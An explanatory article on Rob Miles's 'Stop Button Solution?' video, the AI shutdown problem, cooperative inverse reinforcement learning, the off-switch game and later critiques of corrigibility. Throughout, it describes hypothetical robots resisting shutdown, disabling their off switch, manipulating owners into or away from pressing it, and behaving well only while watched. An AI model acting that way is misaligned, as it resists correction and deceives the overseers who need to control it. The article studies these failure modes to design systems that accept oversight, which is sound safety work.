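# Rob Miles's "Stop Button Solution?" video and the argument that an uncertain robot would let itself be switched off

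## What problem does the video answer, and what does it say?

"Stop Button Solution?" is a 20-minute video about artificial intelligence (AI) safety, which the YouTube channel Computerphile released on 3 August 2017. The presenter, Rob Miles, is a science communicator who specialises in AI safety, runs his own YouTube channel on it and helps research institutes explain their work, according to the programme notes to Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021). In *AI "stop button" problem* (2017), which Computerphile released on 3 March, Miles argued that a capable robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. He answers that argument in the August video with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a way of building robots that try to give people what they want without knowing exactly what that is. The episode listing in TheTVDB's *Stop Button Solution?* (2020) describes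 the idea as "a promising solution".

### The robot that makes tea

The stop-button problem is how to build a capable AI that shuts down when people press its stop button, and that neither prevents nor causes the press. Miles took the problem from the research literature. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues (2015) studied several ways of writing an AI's goals so that it would shut down safely when the button was pressed. They found none that met all their requirements, and described the problem as "wide-open". They call an AI corrigible if it is willing to accept correction or shutdown from the people responsible for it. Miles had suggested the word in 2014.

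Miles's example is a tea-making robot with general AI, able to reason about the world as broadly as a person does. Its reward function gives each outcome or action a number, which the robot tries to make as large as possible. A cup of tea on the owner's desk earns a high number, and nothing else earns anything. According to Summify's *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, a machine-made summary of the March video, a baby is in the robot's path. The reward function doesn't include babies, so the robot has no reason to go round the baby. The owner rushes to press the stop button, but the robot fights the owner off because it couldn't deliver the tea if it were stopped.

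A robot doesn't need malice or a built-in wish to survive to resist being switched off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had made the same point in *Shutdown problem* (2016), arguing that even the goal of bringing the user coffee implies avoiding shutdown, since a machine that is off can't bring coffee. The problem comes from the robot's ability to reason about the world in general. Miles told Clearer Thinking that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plays far better than any human but poses no such problem, because it deals only with the board and pulling out the plug is not a move in Go. A robot that reasons about kitchens, owners and buttons can treat a hand moving towards the button as an obstacle, just as it would a closed door.

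An obvious fix is to reward the robot for being switched off, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose, for illustration, that tea is worth 10 points and the robot has a 95% chance of delivering it. Going for the tea is then worth 9.5 points on average. If a press of the button earns 5 points, the robot still resists being switched off. If a press earns 10, the same as tea, the robot does best to press the button itself as soon as it is switched on, because that is quicker and more certain than making tea. Only a reward of exactly 9.5 would leave it indifferent, and it would stop being indifferent as soon as its chance of making tea changed.

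Moving the button out of the robot's reach does not remove its incentive to control whether the button is pressed. A robot that gains from a press can frighten or trick the owner into pressing, while one that loses by it can take care around the baby for as long as the owner is watching, ready to press the button. Miles compares this with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner under test than on the road. In the 2021 interview he described a robot that behaves as its owner wishes until the owner can no longer switch it off, and then pursues its own goal. Good behaviour during a trial is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Keeping the button secret does not help for long either, because a general AI that learns about people will work out that they would want one.

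In the interview, Miles said that writing out in advance a full list of what the reward function should protect is a "non-starter". A designer could add the baby, then the vase, the cat and the carpet, but he argued that even if the 20 things that matter most are protected, a strong optimiser will sacrifice the 21st for a slightly better chance of tea. The August video starts from the idea that if nobody can write down the right reward function, perhaps a robot can learn it.

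Philosophers still disagree about what a solution would have to achieve. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The last condition rules out a robot that does nothing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Miles's version keeps the ban, and his tea robot shows why someone might want it.

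### Learning a goal by watching

Miles first explains the two techniques behind the answer, according to Summify's *Stop Button Solution?*, a machine-made summary of the August video. The older one is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and receives rewards or penalties from its surroundings. By trial and error, it learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as it can. The agent has to divide its time between actions that have worked and actions it hasn't tried, or it may settle early on a mediocre habit. Reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given, but the tea robot's reward function was the part that went wrong.

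Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses driving to show the appeal. A programmer writing a self-driving car's reward function by hand would have to list every behaviour that matters and give each a weight, including exactly how much more a pedestrian counts than a stop sign. An IRL program instead uses records of people driving to look for the reward function that explains how they drove.

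That inference needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to their wishes. Standard IRL makes the strong assumption that the person is an expert who acts optimally, so every action shows what they value. Miles objects that people often act less than optimally. If a driver misses a turn, for example, the robot may wrongly learn that the driver preferred not to take it. A demonstrator also won't encounter every situation the robot may later face. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the method implicitly assumes that the robot only watches and that the human acts alone, ignoring the robot's need to learn.

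### A game with one secret

Miles presents a proposal from four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with the example of a robot that watches its owner in the morning and can easily infer that the owner wants coffee. If the robot adopted the owner's reward function as its own, it would want coffee itself, which wouldn't help the owner. It should want the owner to have coffee. The owner's reward should be its fixed objective from the start, and only its estimate of what produces that reward should change.

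The coffee example also shows the limits of learning only by watching. If the owner simply makes a cup as efficiently as possible, the robot does not learn where the backup coffee is kept or what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. It would learn more if the owner explained the steps and showed it the cupboard, and if it could ask what the button with the steam symbol does and try making a cup under guidance, even if nobody could drink it. Standard IRL allows none of this, because the human is not teaching and the robot cannot ask questions.

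Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) makes room for it by turning the whole affair into a game, which later writers also call an assistance game. Human and robot share the human's reward function, but only the human knows it. In symbols, a CIRL game is

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions open to the human and to the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, $\theta$, captures what this human cares about. $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward both players receive when the human does $a^H$ and the robot does $a^R$ in state $s$. $P_0$, which both players know, is a probability distribution over starting states and values of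 $\theta$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and of $\theta$. Only the human sees $\theta$. In each round, both players see the state of the world, act, and see each other's actions. The best pair of policies has the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. Both players earn more when the robot knows more about $\theta$, so the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach without a separate rule requiring it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" to this incentive to help each other.

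Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best teacher sometimes departs from expert behaviour, using a small example about office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple is worth $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, a slight preference for staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour concludes that $\theta$ is below one half, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own turn is then worth 1.00, so she loses 0.02 on her turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

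Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$ to her, while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever $\theta$ is. One of each is therefore the better choice when $\theta$ is above 41/92 and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). The pure expert would choose it only when $\theta$ is exactly one half.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated grid, where some squares carried more reward than others. A program in the human's role steered the robot for the first half of the run. The robot inferred the reward function by a standard IRL method, then started again from a random square and acted alone. Expert demonstrations went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that square was. Demonstrations designed for teaching went to both of the good areas. The researchers compared the two kinds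 over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, in a simpler and a more complex version of the task. The teaching demonstrations did better on every measure, including how much reward the robot lost through not knowing the true function. The robot lost the least reward when it expected a demonstrator who was good but imperfect. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, it could not distinguish between the many reward functions that would make the same route best.

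That experiment involved no people. It measures what a good teacher would gain, not whether ordinary owners teach that way, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to do so. The best pair of policies also requires the human and the robot to have agreed in advance how each will interpret the other, as if someone could program them both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality". CIRL drops the assumption that people act optimally when alone, but its ideal solution requires them to teach optimally, which is hardly a weaker demand.

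Computation was another obstacle, because games in which two players hold different information are known to be hard to solve. CIRL is easier than most, since only $\theta$ is hidden and the robot can condense everything it has seen into one set of probabilities over $\theta$. Even so, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* describes CIRL games as intractable up to 2018, and offers a method that cut the work by an exponential factor. In August 2017, Miles was presenting a mathematical framework with toy examples, and no one had a tea-making robot that used it.

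### What a press tells the robot

In the kitchen example, the CIRL robot thinks its owner probably wants tea. It sets off towards the baby, and the owner lunges for the button. The robot in the March video treated this as an obstacle because it already knew its reward function and could learn nothing from a press. The CIRL robot does not know its reward function, but its owner does. According to Summify, Miles argues that the robot takes the attempted press as a sign that its action does not serve the reward it shares with the owner. Stopping is then the better choice by the robot's own standard, so it has a reason to let the owner press the button.

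The tea robot's other failures seem to go away as well. This robot gets no reward for the button press itself. If it presses the button unprompted or scares the owner into a needless press, the owner goes without tea and the robot's score falls too. If it faked good behaviour, it would lose the corrections it needs. The designer also does not have to balance the value of the button against the value of the tea, which did not work in the March video.

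Miles's argument is informal, and it depends on the robot being unsure and the owner knowing better. The 2016 paper is about teaching and learning and contains no stop button. The same four researchers supplied the mathematics separately in the off-switch game, a one-round model in which a robot acts at once, switches itself off, or waits and lets a human decide.

The video ends with the worry that the robot may not stay uncertain. After watching its owner for long enough, it may become very confident about what the owner wants. If the owner then reaches for the button, the robot may conclude that the owner is making a mistake, and carry on. It might sometimes be right, if the owner has misread the situation. But that would do little to reassure an owner who installed the button in case the robot was wrong, because the robot would now be deciding which presses to obey.

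### Reception

Boing Boing, a widely read blog, shared the March video within a week of its release. Miles had not yet presented CIRL, so readers there were responding only to the problem. Several thought it was contrived. In the comment thread, *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, one reader complained that Miles had added an unstated preference for "quick, easy" solutions. The reader argued that if designers can add such a preference, they can also add a rule that cuts the reward for tea to zero as soon as the robot notices someone going for the button.

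The complaint about smuggling fails, because a robot that maximises its average reward will favour the surer route without any added preference. The proposed rule does better, since it removes the robot's reason to fight once the attempt is under way, but it also gives the robot a strong reason to prevent any attempt by locking the door or hiding the baby from view. Another reader defended Miles, pointing out that "make tea" stands in for a far more complex goal and that there is no simple solution. A further commenter thought long-term thinking was a simple solution, if the robot's desire is to do as much of what its owner wants as possible. CIRL addresses how to give a robot that desire.

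Reactions to the August video are harder to trace, but Miles's later remarks give some indication of how he came to see the field. In a May 2021 episode of Clearer Thinking, he and the host, Spencer Greenberg, went through proposed ways of controlling advanced AI. Miles retold the story of the tea robot with a vase in place of the baby, but soon asked to drop it because, he said, any specific example ends up sounding silly. They discussed capping reward, confining an AI to a text terminal, penalizing it for changing the world too much, and having one AI guard another. They did not discuss CIRL, but Greenberg chose most of the topics, so the omission is only weak evidence that Miles had changed his mind.

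The closest they came to it was a proposal to train a system on examples of what people like and dislike, and to use its predictions as the reward function. Miles doubted that the predictions would stay accurate once an AI was optimising for them. An image classifier can label a picture of a panda correctly, then label it a gibbon with 99% confidence after a change too faint for a person to see. A powerful AI seeking the highest predicted approval would likewise be drawn towards situations unlike any in the training examples, where the predictions are least reliable.

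He called iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling the most promising approaches. In both, people use the AI under development to help them build and supervise its more capable successors. He liked these methods because they might make a system safer and more capable at the same time. A method that makes a system safer but less capable, he said, is of little use if a more reckless developer builds advanced AI first. He also thought there was something "pretty powerful" in debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them.

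## Why would a robot unsure of human wishes let itself be switched off?

Miles argued informally that a robot unsure of its owner's wishes would let the owner switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already turned that argument into a small mathematical model. The model makes it possible to calculate how much the robot gains by letting a person decide, and how unreliable the person can be before the gain disappears.

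"The Off-Switch Game" was partly an attempt to settle a dispute with some AI researchers, who held that a machine would resist being switched off only if someone programmed it to protect itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the paper's four authors, told the AI risk podcast host Daniel Filan (2021) that his co-author Stuart Russell kept running into this subject in debates, and that people were missing what seemed to the four of them a clear point about incentives. Asked whether the paper had convinced anyone, he said "not really", mostly because the people they were arguing with had moved on to other concerns.

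### Three moves and a reply

The robot is considering an action, such as crossing the kitchen to make tea. The action is worth $U$ to the human, where a positive $U$ means she is better off with the action than with the robot switched off. She knows $U$. The robot wants $U$ to be high, as in any CIRL game, but has only probabilities for its possible values.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either press the switch or let the action go ahead.

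| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would press | Payoff if the human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | $U$ |

The game lets the robot choose whether the switch works. Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan that the game is meant to measure the incentive to escape oversight, so it has to include a way of escaping. In practice, a clever robot might escape by keeping people away from the button.

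The robot can be unsure about $U$ even if it knows the human's preferences perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot might lack some fact that she has, and so choose an action she knows to be disastrous. If the owner can see the baby on the kitchen floor and the robot can't, the owner knows more about $U$ even if they care equally about the baby's safety.

The robot's incentive to defer is the difference between what it expects from deferring and what it expects from the better of its other two moves:

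$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\, 0\}$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and $E$ is the average over the values of $U$ that the robot thinks possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Deferring yields $U$ when she allows the action and nothing when she presses the button, so it is worth $E[\pi(U)U]$. Acting is worth $E[U]$, and switching off is worth 0. The robot defers if $\Delta$ is positive and bypasses her if $\Delta$ is negative.

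A little algebra puts the same quantity in a more revealing form:

$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[-U(1-\pi(U))],\; E[\pi(U)\,U]\,\}$$

The first term is the gain from deferring rather than acting. Since $1-\pi(U)$ is the probability that she presses the button, this term is positive when the actions she would stop are bad on average. The second term is the gain from deferring rather than switching off, and it is positive when the actions she would allow are good on average. Both terms can therefore be positive even if she sometimes makes mistakes.

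### A human who makes no mistakes

Suppose first that the human is perfectly rational, so she allows the action when $U$ is zero or more and presses the button when $U$ is negative. Deferring then yields $U$ if the action is good and 0 if it is bad. For every value of $U$, that is at least as much as the robot would get by acting or by switching itself off. An option that is never worse can't be worse on average, so $\Delta$ is never negative.

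If the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives. It beats acting in the bad cases and beats switching off in the good ones. In symbols, with $\Pr$ for the probability the robot gives to an event,

$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Both are above zero if the action could turn out either good or bad. This is Theorem 1 of the paper, and it holds even if the robot is almost sure its action is good.

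If the robot is instead completely certain of the action's value $u$, then $\Delta = -u(1-\pi(u))$ when $u$ is positive and $\Delta = u\,\pi(u)$ when $u$ is negative. (The paper prints these two cases swapped.) In both cases $\Delta$ is never positive, so the robot is at best indifferent to having a working switch, and any chance that the human decides wrongly gives it a reason to bypass the human. The tea robot in the March video was in this position.

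Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields $8 - 4 = 4$ on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers to a rational human, she allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one. Deferring therefore yields 8 on average, so $\Delta$ is $8 - 4 = 4$, which comes entirely from the harm she prevents.

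Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had anticipated the proof in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper. Someone who sees the evidence before deciding can pick a different option for each possible finding, rather than one option for every case, and can still pick the original option if nothing they find changes their mind. The human's reply is evidence of this kind, because the robot learns from it whether $U$ is positive or negative.

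A lightning strike would also switch the robot off, but it would give the robot no information about $U$. In the example, the rational human presses the button with probability 0.2. If lightning strikes with the same probability, a robot that leaves itself exposed gets its average of 4 only 80% of the time, for an expected value of 3.2. It would get 4 by shielding itself and acting, so it has reason to shield itself. The human shuts the robot down just as often, but she presses only in the bad cases. Leaving the decision to her is therefore worth 8, and the robot has reason to leave the button alone. More generally, if shutdown comes at random with probability $q$, staying exposed to it is worth $(1-q)E[U]$. This always lies between 0 and $E[U]$, so it can't beat the better of the two.

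### A human who does

Real people press buttons by accident and fail to press them when they should. Suppose the human in the example makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring now yields $8(1-e) - 4e$, or $8 - 12e$. Acting still yields 4, so the robot defers only when $e$ is below one third.

That limit is high, but it falls quickly as the robot grows more confident. If the robot thinks that the action is good with probability 0.98, acting is worth 9.4 points and deferring is worth $9.8 - 10.2e$. The robot then stops deferring once the human errs more than about 4% of the time. The limit also depends on how much harm a bad action would do. If the bad outcome loses 200 points instead of 20, the limit goes back up to 29% at the same level of confidence.

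| Robot's belief | Acting | Deferring | $\Delta$ with no errors | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (80%), −20 (20%) | 4 | $8 - 12e$ | 4 | 33% |
| +10 (98%), −20 (2%) | 9.4 | $9.8 - 10.2e$ | 0.4 | 4% |
| +10 (98%), −200 (2%) | 5.8 | $9.8 - 13.8e$ | 4 | 29% |

The model also includes no penalty for taking up the human's time. In the second row, a robot that lost half a point by waiting for an answer would not ask even a human with perfect judgment.

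Of the two kinds of mistake, only needless presses give the robot a reason to disable the switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any belief and any pattern of error. They found that the robot's best move depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. In the first row of the table, if the owner's only fault is needless pressing, deferring is worth $8 - 8e$, and the robot bypasses an owner who stops more than half of the good actions. If the owner's only fault is failing to press, deferring is worth $8 - 4e$, which never falls below the 4 points from acting, because a missed press lets the robot do what it would have done anyway.

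The comparison with the value of information also fails when the human can make mistakes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows this with an example of Russell's, in which a robot called Rob wonders whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, then booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. Neth changes the range to between −10 and 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, and Rob stops deferring if Alice misstates her wishes more than about 1.2% of the time.

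At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. Good's theorem still holds, since Rob loses nothing by listening. But the theorem guarantees only that a robot will listen to the human. It gives the robot no reason to let the human make the final decision, as deferring requires and an owner with an off switch would want.

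Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer to a human. They argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board should not give the toddler an off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving or respond sensibly to one. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that an adult passenger may be a poor judge too, since someone who has just turned their attention back to the road could easily do worse than the car's best guess.

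To study cases between the toddler and the perfect judge, the paper uses a noisily rational human, who usually chooses the better option and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and $\beta$ measures how erratic she is. As $\beta$ approaches zero she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit she comes to decide by the toss of a coin. In the first example, a human with $\beta = 10$ stops the good action 27% of the time and allows the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring to her is worth about 5.4, so the robot still does it. With $\beta = 20$ those rates rise to 38% and 27%, deferring is worth 3.9, and the robot acts without her.

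The paper's second theorem separates the robot's doubt from the human's judgement. It assumes that the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

$C$ stands for a correction, in which the human overrides the robot's best guess. If $\mu$ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, and a correction means the human presses the button. If $\mu$ is negative, a correction means the human lets the action go ahead. The robot would expect to lose $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ if corrections came at random.

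The other term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on $U$. The slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how much more likely she is to allow an action when it is slightly better, so its average is high when her decisions follow $U$ closely. The term is this average multiplied by $\sigma^2$, the robot's uncertainty. The robot therefore gains little from her good judgement when it is almost certain of $U$, and it gains nothing if she decides at random, however uncertain it is.

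The formula follows from a standard property of the normal distribution, $E[U\pi(U)] = \mu E[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)]$. When $\mu$ is positive, the alternative to deferring is to act, which is worth $\mu$. Subtracting $\mu$ leaves $\sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)]$ minus $\mu$ times the probability of a press. When $\mu$ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0.

The first example had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 12. For a bell curve with the same mean and spread, and a perfectly rational human, the first term is about 4.5, the second about 1.5, and $\Delta$ about 3. If $\sigma$ falls to 2 while the mean stays at 4, $\Delta$ is less than 0.02. The robot would still defer to a perfect judge, but almost any human error or drawback to deferring would make it stop.

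For a noisily rational human, the average slope equals $E[\pi(U)(1-\pi(U))]/\beta$. It is small if she is very erratic, because $\beta$ is then large. It is also small if the robot can predict her answer, as when she almost always presses, because a predictable answer teaches it little. In *The Off Switch*, a set of slides on the same work, Hadfield-Menell concludes that the robot's uncertainty has to grow with the human's error if the robot is to stay corrigible.

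### The price of doubt

A designer might therefore want to make the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test this with a designer who builds robots for customers she has never met. She knows from market research how widely their preferences vary, and each customer gives the robot a rough indication of what the action is worth to them. She can program the robot to treat that indication as less reliable than it is, which keeps the robot unsure for longer and strengthens its incentive to defer.

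If the designer adds extra doubt, the robot also becomes less useful, because it ignores information it could have used. Its average value to customers is highest when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. Pressing the button can stop a bad proposal, but the robot still doesn't know what to propose instead. Suppose that one action is worth 10 and all the others are harmful. A robot that knows the good action delivers 10. If the robot doesn't know, it proposes an action at random, and a rational human stops it unless the action is the good one. It then delivers 5 on average with two actions and 1 with ten. It never does any harm, but it is too unhelpful to sell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect oversight to become harder to preserve as an AI's decisions grow more complex, which is a problem because a stop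 button matters most on a machine that can do almost anything.

### Wanting the switch to work

The off-switch game was a response to the 2015 corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues, who had tried to make a robot accept shutdown without having it learn anything from a button press. Their agent has one reward function for normal operation and another for shutdown, plus a correction that makes it expect the same total reward whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it will not give up any reward to make a press more or less likely.

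An agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. They prove that it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command.

Indifference can also give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. The correction makes the agent value each plan as if the button will stay unpressed. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button must mean heads, so the agent values that plan at 10. It therefore builds the arm and gets shut down whenever the coin lands tails, even though the correction was meant partly to stop the agent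 from causing its own shutdown.

A robot in the off-switch game has a positive reason to keep the switch working. In the first example, it expects 8 points with a working switch and a rational human, and 4 without them, so it would give up to 4 points to repair a broken switch. It would not build the arm, because pressing the button after tails does nothing for the human. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the two papers differ mainly in what they assume about the agent's beliefs. The agent in the 2015 paper can't learn anything more about its reward, so it can be indifferent at best. The robot in the off-switch game can learn from the human's decision. That decision is its only source of information in the model, though "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that a real robot might have others.

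Soares and colleagues had already considered and rejected the idea of making an agent uncertain about its reward function. They agreed that such an agent might appear to change its preferences as it learned. But they expected it to resist if its programmers tried to correct a mistake in how they had told it to learn what people want.

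## What must be true for the argument to work?

### The robot's assumptions are correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a small game around the kind of programming mistake that worried Soares and colleagues. A robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth $2 - 52\theta$. $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. She orders one of the actions, and the robot treats her order as evidence about $\theta$ before deciding for itself.

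One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the value of the risky action as $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. This robot is as unsure about $\theta$ as a working one, but nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would change its choice, because it calculates that the risky action is better than the safe one either way.

| Robot | $\theta$ | Share of games | Robot's choice | Worth to the human |
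|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 45% | Risky | 2 |
| Working | 1 | 45% | Safe | 1 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | Risky | 2 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | Risky | −50 |

Even if every working robot chooses correctly, the average is −1.05, and no orders from the human can make it positive. The 5% of games in the last row subtract 2.5 from the average, more than all the other games add.

Giving the human a shutdown command, worth 0, doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and so ignores the command. Its model allows for a human who occasionally chooses at random, so it can attribute the command to a random choice. The off-switch game's guarantee applies to a robot that thinks its action might be harmful, but the faulty robot is unsure only how good its action is. This is model mis-specification, an error in the assumptions built into the robot, and the robot can't correct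 it by learning within those assumptions.

The numbers are invented, but a rarer fault could also make the average negative if it did more harm. If only one robot in a hundred had the sign error, a loss of 300 would be enough. Carey notes that wrong starting probabilities could have the same effect as a wrong sign.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the shutdown command. The human can order the safe action every time, and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path. Working robots score 1 and faulty ones score 0, for an average of 0.9. But this result holds only if the robot has to pass through a state in which the button works. If the faulty robot can bypass that state, it does so to avoid the small chance of a press it would consider mistaken, and the average is negative again.

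Adjusting the reward for shutdown doesn't reliably close that route. If the reward is too large, a working robot shuts itself down, as the tea robot did. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have earned by continuing, the robot stays within reach of the button when bypassing the button state would lose it even a little reward. It bypasses that state if doing so gains it slightly more, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts.

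A shutdown button is meant for times when other safeguards have failed, so Carey argues that it shouldn't depend on the robot having the right reward function, starting probabilities or way of classifying actions. He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, and a robot with no incentive to remove it.

### Some disobedience helps

Perfect obedience has drawbacks too, as the case of the toddler in the self-driving car showed. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence about $\theta$ and then does whatever looks best. If the second robot's model is right, it never does worse than the first on average, and it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. All of its advantage comes from disobeying, since a robot that always obeys can do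 only as well as the person giving the orders.

People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from a robot that can overrule them, but the gain takes longer to arrive because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

Milli and colleagues then examine what happens if the robot's model is wrong. If the model leaves out something people care about, the robot obeys too little. For example, the designer of a heating controller might assume that owners want the house either as warm as possible or as cold as possible. For either kind of owner, turning the heating up or down is better than leaving it alone, so the controller never obeys an order to leave it alone. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot of this kind can't follow an order unless it is best under at least one of the reward functions the robot considers. If the model instead includes irrelevant considerations,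 the robot obeys more, and still does better than one that always obeys. A designer who is unsure what to include should therefore err towards including more.

They also propose a way for a robot to notice that its model is wrong. As Carey describes it, the robot follows every order for a fixed number of rounds, then checks how well its model predicts those orders. The robot starts to use its own judgement if the predictions are accurate, and otherwise obeys from then on.

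Carey shows how a robot could pass this check and still be dangerous. Suppose it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same. During the trial, the human always orders the good action, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly. After the trial, it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down. The check can find gaps in the robot's understanding of what humans want, but it misses this fault because the robot misclassifies the evidence it uses for the check.

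The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. In the long run, Milli and colleagues want robots to decide intelligently when to obey, but they say designers should err on the side of obedience while the models are unreliable.

### The robot judges human error correctly

A robot with the right reward function can still be wrong about how often people make mistakes. To reduce the robot's choice to five numbers, Wängberg and colleagues used game theory, which deals with rational players. They therefore replaced the error-prone human with a rational player who sometimes wants what is good for the human and sometimes wants the exact opposite. Because the human has only two options, a mistake leads to the same button press as deliberate sabotage.

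Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, $g$ its average benefit if it is good, and $h$ its average harm if it is bad. Let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the probabilities that the human decides correctly about a good action and a bad one. The robot prefers acting at once to deferring when

$$p\,(1-r_+)\,g > (1-p)\,r_-\,h$$

The left side is what needless presses would cost, and the right side is the harm that correct presses would prevent. (The condition printed in the paper has an error in its first term; this version follows from the payoffs.)

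All five numbers are the robot's own estimates. Take the earlier action, worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the owner chooses wrongly 5% of the time, deferring to her has an expected value of 7.4. A robot that thinks she chooses wrongly 40% of the time values deferring at only 3.2, so it acts without her for an expected 4. She loses 3.4 in expected value and can't use the off switch, even though the robot's other four estimates are correct. If the robot overrates her judgement instead, it keeps deferring, so she can still switch it off.

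A designer might therefore want the robot to believe that people never give misleading answers. Neth doubts this is feasible. Many tasks, including the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate picture of human psychology, and developers are unlikely to use an AI that can't conceive of people misleading it.

Milli and colleagues propose a more modest remedy. Their robot adopts the value of $\theta$ that makes the human's orders so far most likely, instead of averaging over all the values it thinks possible. It takes the same actions even if it has misjudged how erratic the human is, and it is more willing than other robots of its kind to follow the human's first order. But it isn't the best possible robot when its model is right.

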